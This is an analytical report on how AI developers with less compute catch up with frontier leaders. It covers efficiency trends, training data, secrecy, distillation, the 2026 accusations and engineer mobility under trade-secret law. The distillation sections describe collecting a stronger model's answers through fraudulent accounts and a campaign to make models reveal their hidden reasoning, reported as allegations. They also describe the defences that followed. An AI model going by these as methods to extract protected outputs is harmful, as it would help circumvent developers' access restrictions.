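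As a separate check, *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses prices to measure the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with a finished model. With the effect of cheaper hardware removed, that cost falls by a factor of about three each year for open-weight models. This figure measures efficiency in running models, so it can't establish how fast training improves.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Fall per year | Range |
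|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (recalculated later) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | Common capability scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, 2023–2025 | Lines through the models that used least compute | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200×, around an overall view of 20× |
| Ho's newsletter, 2026 | All training | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |
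| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | Running open-weight models | Prices adjusted for hardware | 3× | not given here |

For catch-up, the most reasonable estimate is about tenfold. The threefold estimate leaves out the later stages of training, and the sixtyfold estimate depends on an average that a few extreme levels pull upwards. But the evidence is poor, and fivefold or twentyfold would be hard to rule out.

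### A few big inventions

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with the changes developers have visibly made. Ho points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the earlier gains. They trained small models with one modern component removed at a time, and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that a model with all the components would be 21.7 times as compute-efficient as an older kind of model, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

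The LSTM, an older design, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Since 2017, developers have largely replaced it with the Transformer, which compares all the words in a passage with one another. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to a typical large model of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² FLOP) and estimate that the switch to early Transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. Developers had also been putting too much compute into bigger models and too little into more training text, which wasted more compute as models grew. Correcting this gave a further 3.7-fold reduction. Everything else contributed about 2.6-fold, for a total of roughly 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale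 account for 88 percent of the gain.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would deliver in a decade. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped large developers far more than small ones.

The study's experiments can't fully support the large estimates. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure relies on extending a trend by about five powers of ten, and a small error in the slope would change it greatly. The study also includes no experiments on training data and stops at 2023. Even its own total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 estimate.

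The finding about small developers also matters less here. An H100 running at 40 percent utilisation completes 10¹⁶ FLOP in about 25 seconds. At October's rental price, a follower with $1 million can buy around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3,360-fold. Such a follower benefits from the Transformer almost as much as anyone, but that gives it no advantage over a leader that already used one.

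A follower with a fixed target gets each of these savings only once. If leaders train bigger Transformers without inventing anything new, their advantage over an LSTM of equal performance keeps growing. A researcher who uses LSTMs as the baseline will then record rapid progress, even though repeating last year's Transformer costs the same as before. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model works on each word. As leaders scale up, the measured efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers. Part of the historical threefold rate may therefore be of no use to a follower.

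MIRI's lines don't have this problem because each tracks a fixed level of capability. They still fell steeply between 2023 and 2025, when nearly every large developer was already using Transformers. Something other than the switch to Transformers must have driven those savings, unless they are mostly an artefact of training for the benchmarks.

### Better data

Better training data is the leading candidate explanation for the falling cost of repeating a capability. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much weaker Llama 2, he writes, but its developers replaced mostly random web pages with large amounts of text aimed at the skills that people test. He compares this to coaching a child for an exam. Millidge argues mainly from experience, but he suggests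 checking the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the improvements came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

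This is direct evidence that data matters, but mainly for small models. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection helps small models most because they have little room for useless text, whereas a large model can absorb almost anything. They also think many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment can't show. Their test also used fairly easy questions, most of them multiple-choice.

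Savings from better data help a follower with little compute more than savings that appear only at large scale. The follower can download a well-filtered collection of text and benefit immediately. The data behind the newest capabilities is harder to get. Leaders pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites and computer systems for models to practise on. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the companies that supply such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion. A follower that cannot afford this data can have a stronger model write some of its training data, if it has access to one.

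Both explanations are probably partly right. Ho notes that models kept improving over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than inventions that help at large scale. He also doubts that data alone explains the whole rate of progress, since progress was still very fast in some studies that tried to exclude models trained on a stronger model's output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data researchers still need.

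### How long a small budget takes

Suppose a training run costs C today and a follower can spend B. Each year, a dollar buys h times as much computing and the capability needs a times less of it. After t years the run costs C/(h × a)ᵗ. Setting this equal to B and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(h × a).

The table illustrates how many years a follower with $1 million would have to wait to repeat a $1 billion training run. It is not a forecast.

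| Yearly software gain (a) | Flat hardware prices (h = 1) | h = 1.4 | h = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 15.3 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

An h of 1.4 corresponds to chips that double their performance per dollar every two years, and 1.49 is Epoch AI's newer figure for the period since 2023. Flat prices are closer to what renters experienced in 2026, and may even be more favorable. They add less than five months if software progress is tenfold, but a year and a half if it is threefold.

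The time a follower must wait to repeat a capability depends on the logarithm of its budget, so raising the budget tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, shortens the wait by only a third.

The result, like the cost of a rented run, leaves out staff, data and failed runs. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs make up less than half of developers' spending on computing for research and development. A follower can skip some of the leader's experiments if it knows which ones worked, but it will still need to run some of its own. The formula also holds only if the yearly gains continue at the same rate and a run hundreds of times smaller can still produce the same capability.

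Above all, *a* should include only savings the follower can use. The 1.57 in the top row comes from published recipes and public text, tested at small scale, and gives a wait of eight years or more. The shorter waits depend on the follower getting better methods and data, some of which leaders keep secret.

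## Secret training methods and how others obtain them

An algorithmic secret usually combines several kinds of knowledge:

- The architecture is the arrangement of calculations inside the model, such as the way it keeps track of earlier text.
- The data recipe covers where the text comes from, how the developer filters it and in what proportions it mixes the sources.
- Reinforcement-learning environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, for instance a faulty program and a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. Training makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time.
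- Settings include how far the weights move at each step and how much text the model processes between steps.
- Records of failed experiments let researchers skip ideas that sounded good and didn't work.

Some of this is short enough to pass on in a conversation. In 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model answers the same question several times. Each answer gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

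advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. GRPO works without the second model that common older methods used to predict an answer's score, and its formula takes only a few lines of code.

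An engineer who knows the formula still has to find suitable questions. If the questions are so hard that every answer fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing. The engineer also has to notice early when a training run is going wrong and know what to change. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) estimated how much practical skill a team needed to replicate GPT-3. With about $10 million for computing, about four people would have been enough if they had a combined two years of full-time experience training models with at least a billion weights. With $2 million, the team would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven developers had, because it could afford very few failed attempts. So a follower without much practical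 skill can compensate by paying for more failed attempts.

### Publishing less

Developers trying to match GPT-3 could read about most of the methods they needed. OpenAI published its paper in May 2020, about four months later than it could have, by Rethink Priorities' estimate. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020 and held back the paper for about nine months. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Rethink Priorities estimated a 70 percent chance that the leading developers would publish less about language models than before. Four months after that forecast, OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's methods.

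Publication dates are therefore a poor guide to what a developer can do. By October 2021, DeepMind had had a rival to GPT-3 for ten months, but an outsider judging by papers alone would have thought it had none.

Since 2024, developers have also hidden part of what their models write. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps are excellent training material for a competitor. Companies typically obscure the full reasoning from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

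These examples suggest that leaders withhold methods, but they don't measure how much. Followers also still publish, including DeepSeek, whose technical reports describe its models in some detail. Leaders read those reports too and can try the methods with more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, points out that leaders and followers copy each other in this way, so the copying doesn't favour followers much.

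### Working out what a rival did

A follower can also discover a method independently, though this seems to have been rare with GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that, without OpenAI's papers, nobody else would have discovered either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind them (formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute and data) for another six months. The 90 percent interval is 1 to 18 months.

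Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped followers up more than donated computing or free software did, because it showed them that the approach worked. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but hadn't realised how useful a much larger language model would be. A developer can't easily keep a model's abilities secret while selling it.

Followers can also infer technical details from a developer's products. A model with fewer weights can usually produce text faster, so Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models they came from. Such clues narrow a follower's search but reveal little about the data or the practice tasks.

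### Three replications

Meta set out to repeat GPT-3 and published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. It had the paper to work from, free software for large training runs, and GPUs up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. Rethink Priorities estimates what each project took:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
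| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta spent about an eighth of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, but experiments and failed attempts took up more than 70 percent of its computing budget, about the same share as at OpenAI. The totals are rough estimates, with a 90 percent interval of $15 million to $130 million for GPT-3, so the similarity in shares may be partly due to estimation error.

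EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 and had not succeeded by late 2022. The biggest obstacle for followers was the cost of compute, and the second was the shortage of experienced people. Since the methods were mostly public, the case provides little evidence about how well secrecy works.

AlphaFold 2 is a better test. In late 2020, this DeepMind program won a competition to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A small academic team then built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from only an outline of DeepMind's design. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the sequences of related proteins, used the Transformer's method of comparing parts of the input with one another, and ended with a stage that handled rotated molecules consistently, but not the detailed architecture, the exact quantity that training minimised, or DeepMind's other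 training innovations.

The two teams published on the same day in July 2021, about seven months after the competition. On one measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's score at 80.3 percent and AlphaFold 2's at 90.2 percent. The academics, working from an outline of DeepMind's method, had trained for four weeks on 64 GPUs, which Epoch AI estimates was roughly half of DeepMind's compute. Some of the ten-point gap may be due to the smaller training run, and the rest suggests how much the unpublished details contributed to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

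The third case is o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and that the model did better with more time to think, but it did not publish the details of its method. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. The real lag was probably longer than four months, because OpenAI must have had o1 working before the announcement. Epoch AI's essayist has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the idea within about two weeks of the announcement.

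Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from its existing model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little compute. If so, the tenfold difference comes mostly from the underlying models and shows very little about how much compute DeepSeek needed to reproduce the reasoning method. DeepSeek may also have benefited from American models, as US officials allege.

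### How distillation works

Distillation lets a follower copy some of what a model can do without learning how its developer trained it. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The follower collects questions in an area where it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code or checking known solutions.
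4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict each saved answer one token at a time.
5. It tests the student and goes back to the teacher with questions about whatever the student still gets wrong.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

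Distillation originally meant training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's, training minimises −Σ p(x) log q(x), summed over all tokens. A customer usually sees only the token that the teacher chose, so the loss reduces to −log q(chosen token). The student learns less from each example because the data leaves out the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens, but anyone with an account can collect this data.

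DeepSeek tested the technique on its own models. It trained several smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, and Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
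| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses most of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA, where random guesses among the four options score 25 percent on average. GPQA's science questions require knowledge as well as reasoning, and a small model can store fewer facts. OpenAI's mini models are similarly weak at recalling knowledge.

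One pass through the data with the 32B model would cost about $1,500. The examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the pass needs about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is some 540 hours on one H100 at 40 percent utilisation, rented at October's price of $2.74 an hour. The answers would cost more, about $40,000 at an assumed $10 per million tokens. A university department could afford both, provided that someone else had already trained the teacher and the student's starting model.

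Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, though it calls the evidence patchy. Savings on a single benchmark can be far larger. Distillation alone probably can't produce a strong reasoning model that works in many settings, because such models also learn by trial and error in practice environments. The follower still has to build those environments and pay for the training. A leader can also limit distillation by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to selected customers.

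### The accusations of 2026

American developers restrict the use of their models' answers for training competing systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using Claude's answers this way, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Claude isn't for sale in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

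Some of these exchanges went beyond copying answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which supplied the scores for reinforcement learning, and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and request data, some of which matched senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a congressional committee that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek staff had written software to collect answers from American models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

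Distillation seems to have mattered more to some of these companies than to others. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train the small Qwen models, so Claude's answers alone can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate, which is 25 times as much text as the Qwen models needed and enough to make a real difference. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models.

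*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), a CNN report from the day of the accusation, included no reply from any of the three companies. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's complaint either.

In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build its Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, responded by pointing out that Fable 5 had come out only two weeks before K3. The company credited K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture.

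Xian's reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5. Two weeks is far too short to train a frontier model, and leaves little time even for a last round of training on Fable's answers. The reply doesn't address the earlier charge that Moonshot had collected data from older Claude models.

OpenAI's September accusation doesn't explain K3 either. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* describes a campaign, run partly by people OpenAI associates with Moonshot, to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. It began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3 came out, with up to 16,000 requests using one technique.

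Other accusations involved much more traffic. Anthropic told two senators in June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges.

The strongest claim so far came that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), in which the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The report also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The objection is partly fair, but DeepSeek presented the number as the cost of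 the final training run alone.

The advisory's details deserve some caution because its dates can't all be right. It lists a dozen models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them came out after that period: GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, though later versions of its models could have used some of the others on the list.

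China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. This argument defends the technique but does not cover the use of fake accounts. Two people close to the Chinese developers instead disputed the importance of distillation, telling Reuters in the investigation carried by The Straits Times that it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. A US official in the same report called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed.

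Both sides have reasons to promote their own account. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls. The Chinese developers want credit for their own research and risk US sanctions if the accusations are believed.

### What happened when leaders blocked it

Anthropic responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns, stricter identity checks, and changes meant to make Claude's answers less useful as training data. It also began sharing warning signs with other developers. The US agencies recommended more aggressive measures, summarised in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Developers can limit how deeply a model reasons for a suspected distiller, vary its style, or switch the account to a weaker model without saying so. An honest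 customer who looks suspicious could therefore pay for worse answers without knowing it.

These defences seem to have had some effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes an unnamed source who partly blames them for delaying the next flagship model of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Another source says they also slowed Moonshot, which has begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. If this is accurate, one developer's defences mostly send followers to another developer, and stopping distillation would require defences at every company with a strong model.

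The delays are also better evidence than any count of exchanges that these two companies relied on distillation, since losing something useless wouldn't have slowed them down. But the evidence comes from a few anonymous people, and the new limits on renting chips abroad arrived at the same time. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects blocked distillation to slow the later training behind intermediate releases, and the chip limits to hurt the large pre-training runs that flagship models need.

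### How long secrecy protects a lead

According to the 2025 essay that ranks the ways followers catch up, techniques are simple once someone has found them. The o1 case supports this, since several developers released reasoning models within months of hearing that the approach worked. The AlphaFold 2 case also supports it, except for the last ten points of its score.

Still, followers that can use published methods and answers from rivals' models run many experiments of their own. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that copying hasn't removed the need for research. That seems right, although some of those experiments presumably test new ideas rather than just rediscovering what OpenAI already knows.

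GPT-3's costs give a rough idea of how much a follower could save by knowing the results of all the leader's experiments. A follower who could have skipped every experiment and failed attempt would have paid only for the $12 million final run and saved the other $37 million, a fourfold reduction. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year, the follower could get the same saving by waiting about seven months. This estimate leaves out the methods themselves, which also make the final run cheaper. Even a follower who knew everything on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a model.

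So secrecy probably protects a broad idea for only a few months after the product appears. The details stay secret longer, but a follower can recover many of them by paying for experiments, which makes secrecy a bigger obstacle for poor followers than for rich ones. A follower can also shorten the search by hiring people who have already run the experiments elsewhere.

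## Engineers who change employers

An engineer who moves from one frontier developer to another knows which experiments worked, which failed and roughly why. The new employer can lawfully use much of this, because trade-secret law protects the old employer's confidential information but doesn't stop people from using the general skill they gained in a job.

### What an engineer may take along

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it. The owner can sue anyone who acquires, discloses or uses it by improper means. Source code, a data recipe and the settings of a training run can all qualify. An engineer's ability to notice early that a run is going wrong is tacit knowledge, which the engineer takes to any new employer.

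Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. An engineer who has watched an idea fail repeatedly won't suggest it to a new employer, and no court can make them forget it. But the official commentary on the model trade-secrets law, which nearly every US state has adopted, says that expensive research proving a process won't work can be a trade secret. That probably protects a table of failed runs, but probably not an engineer's feeling that an idea is a dead end.

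Suppose a developer interviews an engineer who has worked on reinforcement learning. She says that a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, which anyone can work out from DeepSeek's published formula. Then she mentions the range of success rates her old team used to decide which questions to keep. That could be a trade secret, although a competent rival might find a similar range after a few weeks of tests. Finally, she says that this stage of training deserves far more compute than most people think. This last remark includes no numbers or copied files, but it may be more valuable to the interviewer than the range.

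Elon Musk's company xAI claimed that its engineer Xuechen Li revealed secrets behind its Grok 4 model in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, xAI argued that OpenAI wanted the information because it was behind in reinforcement learning. Judge Rita Lin found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed a secret or that OpenAI encouraged him to. She wrote that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that a different ruling could make them liable whenever they did.

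### How many engineers move

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracks careers in a database of more than 650 million professionals. SignalFire (2025) compared staff retention at AI developers, which Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) describes as the share of recruits still at the company at the end of their second year. Fortune (2026) reports a measure by the data firm Zeki, the number of researchers and advanced engineers a company hires for each one who leaves.

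| Developer | Recruits who stay two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The ratio depends on hiring as much as on departures, so its sharp fall may reflect slower hiring. A company that loses 100 people a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 1,200 and a ratio of 2 if it hires 200, but the same number of people take its methods elsewhere in both cases.

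SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). If those ratios compare numbers of people who moved, some of the imbalance reflects the companies' sizes. A company with four times as many engineers as its rival would lose four times as many people to that rival as it gained, even if everyone were equally likely to move.

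Even Anthropic's retention rate isn't high enough to keep a widely known method inside the company. Suppose 20 Anthropic engineers know the method and each has a 20 percent chance of leaving over two years. The chance that at least one leaves within a year is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. At OpenAI's retention rate, it is 98 percent. If only a quarter of those who leave Anthropic join a competitor, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 41 percent. Engineers often leave in groups, which lowers the chance that anyone leaves in a given year but makes the loss bigger.

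In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to return to the frontier by spending heavily on recruitment. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple to staff a new unit called Superintelligence Labs, OODA Loop reports. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* mentions offers in the industry worth more than $100 million over several years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's salaries because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached.

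Departing staff also start their own companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and raised about $2 billion that July. In January 2026, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI. That $2 billion would cover about a sixth of the cost of renting 100,000 H100s for five years at October's price, so a new developer can have excellent engineers but too few chips to use everything they know.

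Fewer people seem to move from American developers to Chinese ones. A Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still at US institutions in 2025. Pay is one likely reason. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' salaries at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Some senior people do move to Chinese developers, such as Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in early 2025.

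DeepSeek doesn't seem to have needed many recruits from American frontier developers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of its researchers in 2025. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and only about a quarter had spent any time at an American institution, often a university. Few of them could have brought methods from an American frontier developer.

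### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for a set time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 it has also barred employers from enforcing clauses that their staff signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

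California also rejects the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which employers in many places can use to argue that a former employee in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that a California court refused to adopt this theory in 2002 because it would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete. A company there therefore can't win just by showing that a former employee has a secret and a reason to use it.

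Most other states enforce reasonable non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all of them nationwide. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that August, two weeks before it was to take effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The rule's failure changed little for Californian developers, whose staff were already free to move.

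Employers have more power in the United Kingdom, where DeepMind is based. British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than necessary. An employer can also put someone on "garden leave", paying them through a long notice period while keeping them away from work. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind imposed non-competes of six months on some engineers working on its Gemini models and a year on some senior researchers.

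When an engineer has to wait a year before joining a rival, much of what they know is out of date by the time they start. If the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, the methods they bring will be far less efficient than current ones. Their judgement stays useful for longer. The engineer also loses a year of practice, so some researchers may avoid employers that insist on the wait.

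### What the studies of non-competes found

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but a competition law it passed in 1985 repealed the ban, apparently without the legislators noticing. Employers could suddenly enforce non-competes, which gave economists an accidental experiment.

Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used this change in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They tracked inventors through US patents, which name the inventor and usually the employer. To cancel out nationwide trends, they compared the trend in job changes in Michigan with that in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to those states, and by more among inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many AI researchers do.

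An 8 percent fall does little to protect a secret. In the example of 20 engineers at Anthropic, the chance that at least one leaves within a year drops only from 89 to 87 percent. The study probably also misses some moves, because a job change appears in its data only when an inventor patents something at both companies. Clauses like DeepMind's may do more to delay moves than to prevent them.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), by Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer, examines job changes among college-educated men in the computer industry. Those living in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 percent more often than the sample average. The study found no such pattern in the Valley's other industries, even though California's ban on noncompete agreements covers them too, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

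Freer movement may also speed up innovation as a whole. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, 2023) examined changes in many states' laws and found that a typical change making non-competes easier to enforce reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent over the next ten years. This suggests that the industry gains more from the spread of ideas than companies lose when staff leave. The study doesn't show that followers gain more than leaders, and patents are a poor measure of AI progress because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

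### xAI's lawsuits

Schliep (2026) reports that AI companies are filing more trade-secret suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal ways to protect their technology. xAI has sued both the departing engineer and the new employer.

xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaching his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a California law on computer access, and fraud. xAI alleges that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and, on the day the last of the money became available, copied confidential files to a personal system. To hide the copying, he allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. According to The San Francisco Standard, xAI says he admitted taking the files, verbally and in a handwritten document.

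Five days after the suit, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order. It barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its offer. The order required only a preliminary look at the evidence and is not a finding that Li stole anything. He has denied wrongdoing, and the suit against him was ongoing in June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). A separate criminal investigation is under way.

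xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. OpenAI replied that Li never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted his copies before he joined.

Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. American judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she had to decide whether they would make OpenAI liable. She found that they described what employees did before joining OpenAI, but nothing OpenAI itself had done. Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* reports her concern that blaming OpenAI for files a worker had kept would come very close to punishing "mere possession".

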